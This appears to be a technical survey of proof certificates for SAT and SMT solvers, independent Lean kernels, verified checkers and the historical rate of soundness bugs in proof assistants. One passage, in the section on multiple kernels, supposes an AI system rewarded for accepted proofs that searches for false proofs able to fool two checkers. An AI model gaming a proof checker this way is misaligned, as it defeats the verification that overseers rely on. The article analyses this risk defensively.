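*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT and used a fast unverified program to add hints to a certificate, then a verified checker to check the result. The unverified program could turn an incorrect certificate into a correct one, but this is harmless because the verified checker confirms that the final certificate refutes the original formula.

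Some solvers, including CaDiCaL, now write LRAT directly. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that a checker can verify CaDiCaL's certificates in less time than the solver took. But CaDiCaL's developers, Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025), found it a major challenge to produce LRAT hints for all of its newer techniques. Their other solver, Kissat, leaves the hints out, which makes its certificates smaller and easier to produce but much slower to check.

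Competition rules encouraged developers to make their solvers produce certificates. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) says the organisers had required certificates in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, and extended the rule to the whole main track in 2020. They dropped an older format because participants found its certificates too complicated to produce and too large to store. According to SAT Competition, entrants in 2025 could choose from several verified checkers.

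### Checking a 59-gigabyte certificate

Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, measured the computing resources needed to check a 58.7 GB certificate. The certificate was for a formula from Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear however one colours the lines between a set of points.

| Task | Time | Memory used for checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
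| Solving the formula | 294 minutes | – | unsat |
| Checking with lrat-check, which is unverified | 11 minutes | 0.6 GB | a verdict |
| Checking with cake_lpr, which is verified | 43 minutes | 12.9 GB | a verdict |
| Checking in Lean | 54 minutes | 4.9 GB | a Lean theorem |
| Solving and checking in Lean at the same time | 347 minutes | 4.9 GB | a Lean theorem |

Verified checking took about a seventh as long as solving. The cake_lpr checker has a correctness proof that extends to its machine code. Lean's checker also has a correctness proof, but Szeider runs it as compiled code, so users must trust Lean's compiler as well. In return they get a theorem that other Lean proofs can use.

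Some certificates are too large to store. Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher used the SAT solver CaDiCaL to show that any 30 points, no three of them on a line, include six that form an empty convex hexagon. Their paper *Happy Ending* (2024) describes how CaDiCaL sent its certificates straight to the checker cake_lpr, which verified them as they arrived. This added little time and avoided storing large files, but it left no certificate for anyone else to check.

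Szeider solved the problem again and ran 174 TB of certificates through Lean in the same way, which he estimates took about a fifth as much computing time as the solving. The checker accepted every certificate, but Szeider does not claim the theorem because the axioms behind it contradict one another. For each run, Lean recorded an axiom that the checker had accepted the incoming data, and an early version of his tool gave the data the same name every time, although the data differed. He has since fixed the tool, but rebuilding the theorem would mean solving everything again.

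### Why SMT certificates are harder

An SMT solver uses a SAT solver to handle "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a formula requires a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b), where f is any function.

1. The SAT component treats "a = b" as a variable P and "f(a) = f(b)" as a variable Q. It finds a solution in which P is true and Q is false.
2. Another component applies the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs, and adds the lemma "not P or Q".
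3. The clauses "P", "not Q" and "not P or Q" contradict each other, so the answer is unsat.

The certificate must therefore justify each lemma as well as the clause steps. For some theories this is easy. If a formula requires 2x + y > 4, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2, the certificate can record that doubling the second condition and adding the third gives 2x + y ≤ 4, which contradicts the first. Other theories need other kinds of justification, and the certificate must also justify the solver's initial rewriting of the formula. The solver cvc5 has more than 660 proof rules.

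Methods that are safe for SAT can fail for SMT. A SAT solver may assume that a variable is true if no clause contains its negation. Suppose a formula requires only x > 0, and the solver represents "x < 0" by a variable that appears in no clause. If the solver assumes that this variable is true, the SAT component still has a solution, but no number is both above and below 0. Philipp's certificates for SMT therefore leave out the DRAT steps that add a clause without deriving it.

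### Alethe, Carcara and the solvers' own formats

*Extending DRAT to SMT* (Hitharth, 2024) lists cvc5, OpenSMT, SMTInterpol, veriT and Z3 as solvers that can produce proofs for at least some theories. These solvers have no common proof format. The closest is Alethe, which began as the output of veriT. Its specification has 103 rules and covers linear arithmetic and uninterpreted functions.

Carcara, an unverified program, checks Alethe certificates. Some steps in these certificates state a fact about whole numbers without proving it. *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL* (Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues) calls such steps *holes* because checking them can take as much work as solving a new problem. Carcara can fill most of these holes in veriT's proofs by getting a detailed proof of the fact from cvc5.

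The main proof format of cvc5 follows the solver's internal reasoning, and a separate C++ program, Ethos, checks the proofs. Relying on Ethos also means trusting the rules it uses, and the bugs in Linux's BCF checker show how much damage a wrong rule can do. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues (2024) wrote a tool that turns cvc5's rewriting rules into Isabelle lemmas, which can then be proved. Support for the Alethe proof format in cvc5 is still experimental, and users should switch off simplification when they use it, according to cvc5's *Proof format*.

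Z3 is the solver that most needs good certificates, because so many verifiers depend on it. But according to Lachnitt and colleagues, Z3's proof steps are so large that they are hard to check, the format has little documentation, and the developers don't plan to fix some known bugs soon. *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (2026) required proofs that a separate program could check. It tested several tools, dropped Z3, and kept cvc5 and another prover, Vampire.

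### Rebuilding the proof in Isabelle, Rocq or Lean

A proof assistant can use a solver without trusting it by turning the certificate into a proof that its own kernel accepts.

- **Isabelle** replays the certificate step by step, with a separate function for each rule. Lachnitt and colleagues made cvc5 write Alethe so that they could reuse the functions built for veriT. They found that several rules were missing and that parts of the code only worked for proofs written the way veriT writes them, so they rewrote much of it. In October 2025 Jasmin Blanchette, who works on this part of Isabelle, tried the cvc5 connection in a development version. He reports in *Architecture problem* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, that it stopped with an error about the experimental format.
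- **Rocq** has SMTCoq, a checker that its developers proved correct. It is fast, but any change to the proof format means proving part of it correct again. It supports veriT only up to the versions of 2016.
- **Lean** has Lean-SMT, which also replays the steps. Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Lean-SMT*, support about 200 of cvc5's rules, most of them through theorems that they proved in advance. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) describes a different method, in which cvc5 only suggests useful facts and Lean's own tools look for a proof.

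Rebuilding the proof can also expose mistakes in the translation. SMT solvers assume that every type has at least one member, while Lean allows empty types. If T is empty, "every member of T is red" and "no member of T is red" are both true, but a solver will report a contradiction. Lean-SMT fails on any step that needs a member of T unless Lean can show that T has one.

Mohamed and colleagues tested three combinations of solver and checker on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from the 2024 solver competition, with a limit of 20 minutes each for solving and checking.

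| Solver and checker | Proofs from the solver | Accepted by the checker | Accepted, with no holes | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 | 73% |
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 | 57% |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 | 17% |

The fourth column matters most, because a proof with a hole leaves part of the solver's reasoning unchecked. Ethos accepted 98% of the proofs it received, but about 15% of those had holes. SMTCoq's low share is partly due to the 13,013 problems that contain "for every" or "there exists". On the other 11,804, it fully checked 35%, compared with 41% for Lean-SMT and 58% for Ethos. All these shares would probably be lower for SMT problems in general, since the researchers chose only theories that Lean-SMT supports and left out strings, bit vectors and floating-point numbers.

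Checking was usually fast. On most problems, Lean-SMT took less than ten times as long as Ethos. On a separate set of 5,000 problems generated by Isabelle, Lean-SMT replayed 98% of the proofs in under a second.

The best result for a program verifier comes from Philipp, whose AI agents modified Z3 to write detailed certificates. The modified Z3 marks any step it can't justify as a hole, and the checkers reject a certificate if its conclusion depends on one. The method certified all 3,726 queries from Verus. But those queries came from example programs and the checkers themselves, and the agents designed the certificate format around this code, so the result does not show how well the method would work on other people's programs.

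Certifying the queries and checking the last step of Verus's translation took about 22 minutes, while Verus took 23. The checking time varied greatly between programs. For the largest set of queries, verification took 75 seconds and the checks took 545.

### What a certificate leaves to trust

A certificate shows that a particular formula has no solution, but not that the formula expresses the original question. Heule and Scheucher therefore also checked the shortcuts in their formula and confirmed that their cases covered every possibility. Szeider proposes writing the translation in Lean and proving it correct, which he tried on five other problems. People then only have to read the final mathematical statement.

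A solver can also give a valid proof about the wrong formula. SMT input may contain commands that add a condition temporarily and later withdraw it. A new solver, Sundance, ignored these commands and combined all the conditions, including the withdrawn ones. When these contradicted each other, it returned unsat with a valid proof for the combined conditions, and Philipp's verified checker accepted it. A checker can avoid this by reading the original input itself and confirming that it contains every assumption in the certificate.

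The checker may also be wrong. Philipp found that lrat-check, the fastest checker in Szeider's table, accepted an empty clause whose hints did not lead to a contradiction. Another unverified checker, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it took variable 010 to be variable 8. Both checkers accepted false proofs that a formula with solutions had none.

Verified checkers are safer, but their proofs may not cover everything they do. In an early version of one of Philipp's checkers, the correctness proof did not cover the code that printed the result. As a test, the agents swapped the two outcomes, and Verus still accepted the program, although it now printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. They then extended the proof to cover the choice of outcome, but the few lines that print it remain unverified.

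### Why verifiers still accept a bare unsat

Most verifiers were built around Z3, and Z3's ordinary proofs are difficult to check. Switching to cvc5 would give better proofs, but developers tune a verifier's queries to one solver, and even a harmless change to a query can make a solver fail to answer. Many queries also use features that the checkers don't support. Philipp's checker, for example, cannot certify queries about strings.

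Certificates also protect only against errors in the solver. They would not have exposed the three Verus bugs that Philipp knew of, which all arose before the solver ran, so a developer with limited time may reasonably test those earlier steps first. But the fuzzing campaigns found hundreds of soundness bugs in solvers, and a certificate protects against solver bugs that nobody has found yet.

Lost speed is a weaker reason. A programmer may run a verifier many times a day and will notice if it takes twice as long, but the verifier could skip certificates during this work and check them once, before release. Hardware model checkers, which look for errors in circuit designs, began producing certificates without losing speed. Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, reports that eight of them produced certificates when the 2024 contest made this compulsory, and that the winner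 beat the previous best tool, which produced none. SMT-COMP added a separate track for proofs in 2022, so an SMT solver could still win the main contest without proving any of its unsat answers.

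## Do second checkers catch what the first one misses?

A certificate lets a simple program check the work of a complicated solver. Lean and Rocq keep a complete proof object, so a second program can check a whole proof in the same way. In March 2026, four months before the Collatz disproof, Leonardo de Moura argued that Lean should have many independent kernels. Lean (2026) gave the reason in a June presentation: "Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone." Besides the official kernel, written in C++, the presentation lists nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean.

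A user who runs several kernels accepts a false theorem only if all of them are wrong about the same proof. How likely that is depends on how much the kernels have in common and on who chose the proof.

### Taking the proof out of the program that built it

Lean's metaprograms share memory with the kernel, so a malicious one can tamper with the kernel's data. A second kernel running in the same process would be open to the same tampering. A tool called lean4export instead writes the finished definitions and proofs to a data file that contains no code, and a separate program can then read the file and check every step.

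Lean's *Comparator* describes how the tool that Lean's developers recommend for suspicious proofs uses these files:

1. The user writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Whoever claims to have proved it supplies a "solution" file with the same statement and a proof.
2. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, which limits where the code can write, and exports the result. It then does the same with the solution.
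3. It compares every definition that the statement relies on. A solution that had changed the meaning of "prime" would fail here.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms that the user has approved, normally Lean's usual three.
5. It gives the exported solution to Lean's kernel and, if the user has switched this on, to nanoda.

Comparator avoids loading Lean's own compiled files. The computer maps these files straight into memory and follows the addresses in them, so someone could use a doctored file to attack the checker.

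Besides the sandbox and the kernel, the user must trust the operating system, the hardware and everything the challenge imports. The user must also not have built the solution beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct, but the sample configuration leaves nanoda off.

Comparing statements is also not enough if the challenge leaves a definition for the solution to fill in. Suppose the challenge asks for a statement P and a proof that P is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The challenge's author wants P to be True or False, but a solution can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator accepts this solution, so Lean requires an additional check, possibly by a person, for such challenges.

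Exporting a proof stops attacks that need to run code next to the kernel, but it doesn't help when the kernel's own reasoning is wrong. With the hash-collision bug, for example, the official kernel rebuilt the same faulty recursor when it replayed the exported proof, according to Lean. Kernels that construct the recursor in their own way rejected the file.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Anyone can submit a checker to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs every submission on the same set of exported proofs. In late November 2026 the set had 150 valid proofs, 97 invalid ones, and 30 cases in which either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support. The arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

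Many of the invalid proofs exploit bugs that a real kernel once had. Two of them come from nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* concerns the recursor, the function behind proofs by induction. An export file includes the recursor's rules, which a checker should compare with rules it constructs itself. Nanoda compared the file's rules with themselves, which always succeeds. The invalid proof supplies a rule for the natural numbers that ignores the induction hypothesis and always returns the result for 0. Nanoda used correct built-in arithmetic for specific numbers and the faulty rule for unknown ones, and this contradiction gives a proof of False.

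The other nanoda bug involved universe levels. Lean writes imax(u, v) for a level that is 0 if v is 0 and otherwise the larger of u and v. A kernel must reject the claim that imax(u, v) + 1 ≤ imax(u, v), because for u = v = 0 it becomes 1 ≤ 0. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* explains that a kernel can wrongly accept the claim if it compares u and v on both sides but ignores the "+ 1". A large universe then fits into a smaller one, which makes it possible to prove False.

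Nanoda's developers have fixed both bugs. Those two bugs and the hash-collision bug, which affected the official kernel but not nanoda, support de Moura's argument, because each kernel has had faults that the other did not share.

The arena had 36 entries in November. Twenty-seven accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, although some of these declined many of them. The other nine accepted between one and six each, making 29 errors in total. All 29 fell on 14 tests, whereas unrelated errors would have been spread widely. More than half fell on five tests about nested inductive types, the feature behind the Collatz bug. Six entries accepted the same proof in this group.

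Some of the 36 entries are variants of each other, which explains part of the overlap. Kefir, for instance, appears twice, once compiled to WebAssembly. An earlier entry, sonanoda, was a copy of nanoda with a faster comparison routine, so it would have inherited any bug in the parts it kept. But the six entries that accepted the same invalid proof come from about four separate projects, so copying doesn't explain all of the overlap. Several people made the same mistake with nested types, which are hard to get right.

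A perfect score shows that a kernel does not repeat the mistakes in the collection. The developers can download the tests, so the score does not measure how a kernel would do on a bug that nobody has found yet. The collection had nearly twice as many invalid proofs in November as when sonanoda took part.

Running a second kernel takes little processor time. The arena's estimates for checking Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, are 34 minutes for the official kernel, 16 for Nanoda and about one for the fastest entry. A more serious problem is that a second kernel can reject a valid proof, and somebody then has to find out which kernel is wrong. Lean4lean rejected seven valid proofs, including a 1.5 GB file on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

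### One false proof in 10,000?

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 false proof in 100, and their errors are independent. Then the chance that both accept a given false proof is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

If each checker accepts one in a hundred invalid proofs, two checkers would both accept one in ten thousand, and three would all accept one in a million. This calculation is the usual reason for expecting a lot from several kernels. It assumes that the checkers fail independently and that nobody chose the proof with the checkers in mind.

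If the checkers' failures are not independent, the second factor should be the chance that the second checker accepts an invalid proof that the first accepted. If that chance is 1/2, the result is 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200, which is 50 times the 1/10,000 that independence would give.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification and wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would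 have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

In a later study of the faults, Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant concluded that writing the versions in different programming languages would not have helped much. Programmers make mistakes on the same difficult cases in any language. The arena's results on nested types look similar, so a kernel in Rust and another in C++ are less independent than you might expect from the different languages.

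These inputs were random, and a proof need not be. Suppose an attacker, or an AI system rewarded for producing accepted proofs, can test as many false proofs as it likes against both checkers. Even if the checkers are independent and each attempt is a blind guess, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%,

and after 50,000 attempts it is over 99%. A search that learns from its failures needs fewer. It can first look for a proof that fools one checker and then vary that proof until it fools the other. The chance that a random false proof passes both checkers then matters much less than whether any such proof exists.

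An attacker may be able to fool two checkers by exploiting a different bug in each. The Collatz disproof exploited one bug in the official kernel and another in nanoda, and the Lean Language Reference warns that the Collatz bug is well suited to such combinations. This can't always work, because an expression that exploits one kernel's bug may make the other kernel reject the whole proof.

A second kernel still helps against an attacker who searches for bugs, because the attacker has to find another one. Suppose the chance that somebody can find an exploitable bug in a given kernel is 1 in 10, independently for each kernel, and that any two bugs can be combined. Adding the second kernel then reduces the risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. This tenfold reduction starts from a much higher risk than the figure of 1 in 10,000 would imply, and it disappears if the user runs an old version with a known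 bug.

### What a verified checker proves

A correctness proof covers inputs that nobody has thought of testing. However, calling a proof checker "verified" can mean either that it accepts a proof only if the rules allow every step, or that the rules themselves are consistent, meaning they can't be used to prove False.

Carneiro (2024) works towards the first claim in *Lean4Lean*. He rewrote Lean's kernel in Lean itself so that he could prove theorems about the code. So far he has formalized the core typing rules and proved basic facts about them, for example that replacing a variable with an expression of the same type keeps a valid step valid. He has also proved some representative functions of the kernel correct.

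The correctness proof is missing two large pieces. One is *unique typing*, the claim that any two types of the same expression are equal by Lean's rules. Carneiro published a pen-and-paper proof of this but later found an error in one of its lemmas, so he now lists unique typing as a conjecture. He still believes it, and the correctness proof needs it in some form. The other piece is an exact account of what inductive types add to the rules, which he calls the largest remaining part of the theory. Several of the kernel bugs of summer 2026, including the Collatz bug, were in this area.

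The proof is only partial, but while verifying the kernel's functions, Carneiro found a soundness bug in the official kernel, which the developers then fixed. Proof attempts find bugs that tests miss because a proof can't be completed where the code relies on a false assumption.

Lean4lean follows the official C++ kernel closely, so proofs about Lean4lean are evidence about the kernel. The similarity also makes it a poor independent check. Carneiro writes that most of the bugs and oddities he found in Lean4lean were in the C++ kernel too, and the Collatz bug was in both. The two programs also share the data structure that represents expressions.

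The consistency of Lean's rules is a separate question. Carneiro earlier proved on paper that they are consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets never reach them. ZFC can't prove that they exist, but many mathematicians accept them. Lean 4 then added nested inductive types and a new rule for structures, so the old proof no longer applies directly, though later work covers some of the changes. According to the POPL 2026 talk abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody had formalised a soundness proof for Lean's theory as of January 2026.

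Consistency alone would not make Lean's theorems believable. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino point out that if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", even though the new theory proves a statement that nobody should believe. They therefore compare what Lean's theory and ZFC can prove. Lean's theory can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, such as the twin prime conjecture, exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can. They have checked part of this argument in Lean. They also suggest that it could lead to a translator from Lean proofs to Isabelle proofs in set theory, which would allow proofs to be checked in a different logic as well as by a different program.

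### Gödel's limit

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So if Lean is consistent, proving in Lean that it never accepts a proof of False requires an added assumption. The theorem doesn't rule out proving in Lean that a checker follows Lean's rules.

Carneiro thinks it unlikely that anybody can prove in Lean that a Lean checker always finishes, because termination proofs for theories like Lean's usually require assumptions about as strong as the theory's consistency. There is also a direct obstacle, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed an expression that Lean's rules let a program simplify forever. Lean4lean therefore gives up after 1,000 nested calls of its main functions, which is enough for all of Mathlib. When it gives up, it rejects the proof, so the limit can't cause a soundness bug.

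Lean's kernel checks Carneiro's proofs about lean4lean, so a bug in that kernel could let it accept a false theorem about lean4lean's correctness. Checking the same proofs with nanoda, or verifying lean4lean in a different proof assistant, reduces this risk.

### MetaRocq, Candle and two newer checkers

MetaRocq does for Rocq what Carneiro is doing for Lean, and is further along. Its developers wrote a type checker for Rocq's core language and proved in Rocq that it follows the language's rules. They assume that every calculation in the language ends, which they can't prove in Rocq for the same reason as in Lean. They also assume, without proof, that the guard checker behaves properly. The project found a bug in Rocq involving *strengthening*, the principle that a valid equality stays valid when variables it never mentions are removed.

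Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, is a verified version of HOL Light. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. Their proof goes further than the others because it covers the whole system, down to the machine code. It holds whatever code a user types, so it rules out the tricks Adams used to get HOL Light to accept a false lemma. Such a proof is easier for HOL than it would be for Lean or Rocq because HOL's logic is simpler.

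| Checker | What the proof shows | What it assumes or leaves out | What users still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean4lean | Basic facts about Lean's typing rules; some of the kernel's functions are correct | Unique typing; the full rules for inductive types | Lean's kernel and compiler, the hardware |
| MetaRocq | A type checker for the core language follows the rules | All calculations end; the guard check works | Rocq's kernel, the compiler, the hardware |
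| Candle | Every exported theorem is valid in higher-order logic | A set theory strong enough to model the logic | HOL4's kernel, the model of the processor, the hardware |

The arena also lists con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust. Neither accepted an invalid proof. Both declined the same nine tests, including a large real project that formalises the Cedar policy language, so they probably share a design and would make a weak pair of independent checkers. The arena's scores don't measure what anyone has proved about a checker. To rely on either one as a verified checker, a user would need its exact correctness theorem and the assumptions behind it. For con-ron, the user would also need to know whether the theorem covers the Rust code or only a model of it.

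### What each defence would have caught in 2026

Lean's developers fixed nine kernel bugs in July and August. Exporting the proof was enough to block three of them. The other six could affect someone who checked an exported proof with the official kernel. The next table shows how other defences would have done against these six. Nobody has yet completed the defence in the last column, a proof that a kernel's source code follows Lean's rules.

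| Fault | Up-to-date nanoda | Lean4lean | Proof about the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments to phantom parameters unchecked | rejects | had the same bug | would expose it, if it covered inductive types |
| Some propositions not recognised from their level | rejects | not reported | would expose it |
| Equality answers that depend on earlier comparisons | rejects the known exploits | not reported | could miss it |
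| Stuck types treated as non-propositions | accepted it | probably not affected | would expose it |
| Reference counter overflow | not affected | runs on the same runtime | would miss it |
| Errors in old versions of GMP | rejects, if it uses other arithmetic code | runs on the same runtime | would miss it |

Nanoda does best, although it accepted the false proof that used stuck types. A proof about the source code would have found that bug, because the code treated a failed calculation as an answer. But such a proof wouldn't cover the memory management or the arithmetic library underneath unless it extended to the machine code, as Candle's does.

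The hash-collision bug is the hardest one for a proof to catch. The extra equalities the kernel accepted were correct by Lean's rules, so a proof that covered only the equality test would have succeeded. Only a proof that also covered the construction of recursors would have exposed the bug.

The string-slicing bug was outside the kernel, but comparator would have rejected the Fermat "proof" unless the user had approved its extra axiom.

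The evidence is thinner for Rocq, because most of the advisories don't mention coqchk. When a bug left universe checking off after a module closed, a separate checker that always enforces universe constraints should have rejected proofs that relied on the bug. MetaRocq's proofs assume that the guard check works, so they would not have revealed the guard bugs.

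## How often do trusted checkers fail?

People who ask how often a checker fails may have any of three quantities in mind:

- The *discovery rate* is the number of soundness bugs that people find in a tool each year.
- The *remaining bugs* are the soundness bugs still in the code, whether or not anyone knows about them.
- The *false-result rate* is the chance that a given theorem or program is wrong even though the tool accepted it.

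A solver with hundreds of remaining bugs can still have a false-result rate close to zero if its users send it only simple formulas, but someone who knows how to trigger the one remaining bug in a proof assistant can get it to accept any number of false theorems.

### Bugs found per year

The Coq developers' list has 56 entries covering about twenty years, or nearly three a year, but the rate of discovery was very uneven. Only six of the 49 repairs date from before 2014, about one every 20 months. The other 43 were made between 2014 and 2024, about four a year.

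New features explain part of the increase because they introduced bugs. But at least 12 of the 43 bugs existed before 2014, and people found them later because they looked harder. Maxime Dénès found or helped find seven of the 11 bugs that developers fixed from 2014 to 2016, so one person's interest can change the rate at which a system's bugs are found.

The clearest example is Stérin's search in March 2026, which found seven proofs of False. At the average rate of the previous twenty years, finding that many would have taken two and a half years. The bugs existed before the search. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates one of the bugs credited to Stérin to Coq 8.20, released about 18 months before the repair.

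A high discovery rate can therefore be good news, because developers can fix only the bugs they know about. The rate may also rise even if the code doesn't change. Kiran Gopinathan, who reported the Collatz bug, argues in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) that finding security bugs is rapidly becoming cheap.

### Bugs still present

Nobody can count unknown bugs, but the developers' list shows how many known bugs an old release contained. Coq 8.4, from 2012, had at least 14 of the 56 listed bugs. The developers repaired the first of these in January 2014, and two were still open when 8.20.0 came out. Version 8.16.0, from 2022, had 15, three of which affected only the separate checker coqchk. Ten years of repairs had not reduced the number much, because new features had introduced new bugs.

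Both counts are minimums, and the one for 8.16.0 probably misses more bugs because people have had less time to find them. Rocq 9.2.0, released in March 2026, also turned out to have more bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes a guard-checker bug that was still in that release in August, and OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes the universe setting that stayed off after a module closed.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many of a second catch have marks. A test of the fuzzer STORM allows a similar estimate for solvers:

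1. STORM rediscovered six of 21 critical bugs that other people had reported, so it finds roughly two bugs in seven.
2. It found 29 bugs of its own.
3. If those 29 are also two sevenths of the total, the total is 29 × 7/2, or about 100.

This would mean STORM missed about 70 bugs that make a solver wrongly return unsat. The estimate is rough, partly because the 21 bugs and the 29 came from different sets of solvers. It is also likely to be low, since bugs that are easy for one searcher to find tend to be easy for others, which makes STORM look more thorough than it is. OpFuzz later found 184 soundness bugs in Z3 and CVC4 alone, although some were wrong sat answers, which STORM cannot detect.

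The same estimate for a proof assistant would require two separate searches of the same version and a count of the bugs that both found.

### The record in one table

| Tool | Period | Soundness bugs found | Who or what found them | Size of trusted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | 2004–2024 | 56 entries, not all shown to prove False | mostly its developers | about 13,000 lines in version 8.4 |
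| Rocq | March 2026 | 7 | Claude Opus 4.6, with experts' hints | no figure |
| Lean 4 | July–August 2026 | 9 | developers and outside researchers, several using AI models | no figure |
| Isabelle/HOL | 2005–2025 | at least 4, no full list | mainly academic researchers | about 18,000 lines |
| HOL Light | up to 2016 | several loopholes through OCaml, no count | Adams | 500 to 900 lines |
| Z3 | September 2019–September 2020 | 157 | OpFuzz | about 436,000 lines, the whole solver |
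| CVC4 | September 2019–September 2020 | 27 | OpFuzz | about 238,000 lines, the whole solver |
| Z3 and cvc5 | one campaign, published in 2025 | 4 | Once4All | no figure |
| Dafny's verifier | three months, published in 2022 | fewer than 10 | XDsmith | no figure |
| Linux eBPF verifier | one month, published in 2024 | 15 | tests that ran accepted programs | no figure |
| BCF checker for eBPF | published in 2026 | 13, including two memory errors | researchers proving a replacement correct | no figure |

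Dividing the number of bugs by the size of the code gives a misleading comparison of Rocq and Z3. Rocq's 56 entries in 13,000 lines make about four per thousand lines, and Z3's 157 in 436,000 make about one per three thousand, which would make Z3 look twelve times as reliable. But the Z3 figure covers one year of one fuzzer's work, and Rocq's covers twenty years of reports from everybody. Z3's line count also includes code that has no effect on its answers, whereas Rocq's covers only the logical core.

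The rows also differ in what they include. Rocq's total includes memory errors and unreported settings, and OpFuzz's includes wrong "sat" answers. Estimates of a single kernel's size vary too. In the 2012 thread that Schmalz began on Isabelle's mailing list, Adams put HOL Light's kernel at about 500 lines, depending on how one counts, and later gave 900.

Two rows for the same tool make a fairer comparison, but the difference between them may only show how hard people searched.

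### Has a soundness bug spoilt a real result?

In both 2012 and 2016, Paulson knew of no published machine proof of a false theorem. In 2016 he added that users themselves had generally noticed the software errors reported in various systems. Mario Carneiro replied that it could not be literally true that nobody had published such a proof. People usually demonstrate a soundness bug by proving a contradiction, which is a machine proof of a false statement. But he did not think any major result had turned out to be subtly flawed because of a bug.

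The known cases since then largely support them. The Collatz disproof and the Fermat "proof" were invalid proofs of important statements, but their makers built them to show a bug. The closest thing to a spoilt result is Szeider's check of the empty-hexagon theorem, where the naming error in his tool left him without the Lean theorem but gave no reason to doubt the mathematics.

Several older faults in Rocq could have invalidated results without anyone noticing. Until the developers tightened the guard condition in 2014, in principle, any proof that relied on propositional extensionality established nothing. Rocq's library on real numbers conflicted with one of the logic's rules from June 2002 until October 2004, when the developers dropped the rule. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, multiplication of large built-in numbers was wrong on 32-bit machines, and the developers warned that any calculation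 with the BigN library on those machines was wrong. The developers' list of bugs mentions no theorem withdrawn because of these faults, but it doesn't describe a systematic search for such theorems either.

Errors that computer checking exposed in published proofs are easier to find than errors in the checkers. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) cites a 2019 paper by Gouëzel and Shchur, who found a gap in a published proof while trying to check it by computer. They repaired the proof and checked the new version in Isabelle.

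The strongest evidence of harm in industry comes from the Linux eBPF verifier. Two of the bugs that Sun and Su found there were security holes in a widely used system, even if nobody attacked it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs when they studied verified distributed systems, and two of them were in the verification tools.

The lack of known accidents is weaker evidence in industry than in mathematics. Mathematicians publish their theorems and other people build on them, so a false one might cause visible trouble. A company that ships a faulty chip or program may never trace the fault to its verifier, and has little reason to say so publicly if it does.

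### What a clean record can prove

In statistics, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the false-result rate when someone has examined N results and found none false. It assumes that each accepted result has the same chance p of being false, independently of the others.

1. The chance that all N results are true is (1 − p)^N.
2. For small p, this is about e^(−pN).
3. It equals 5% when pN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so p = 3/N.

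If the error rate p were larger than 3/N, the chance of seeing no errors in N results would be less than 5%. So after 300 results without an error, p is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

The limit for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, depends on assumptions that do not hold. With roughly 200,000 theorems, the calculation gives an upper limit of 3/200,000, or about one false theorem in 67,000.

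For most of the 200,000 theorems, the main evidence is that Lean accepted the proof and nobody has complained, so people have not examined all of them in the sense that the rule needs. If people would notice only one false theorem in a hundred, the limit becomes 3/(200,000 × 1/100), or about one in 670. A thorough examination takes a lot of work. Bernstein, who spent a few weeks per paper on computer-checked proofs, proved all the theorems of one paper in Lean and then again in HOL Light.

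The results are also not independent, because theorems in a library depend on each other and many exercise the same parts of the kernel in the same way. If they came in groups of 100 that succeed or fail together, Mathlib would count as only 2,000 independent results, and the limit would be one in 670 even if people noticed every error.

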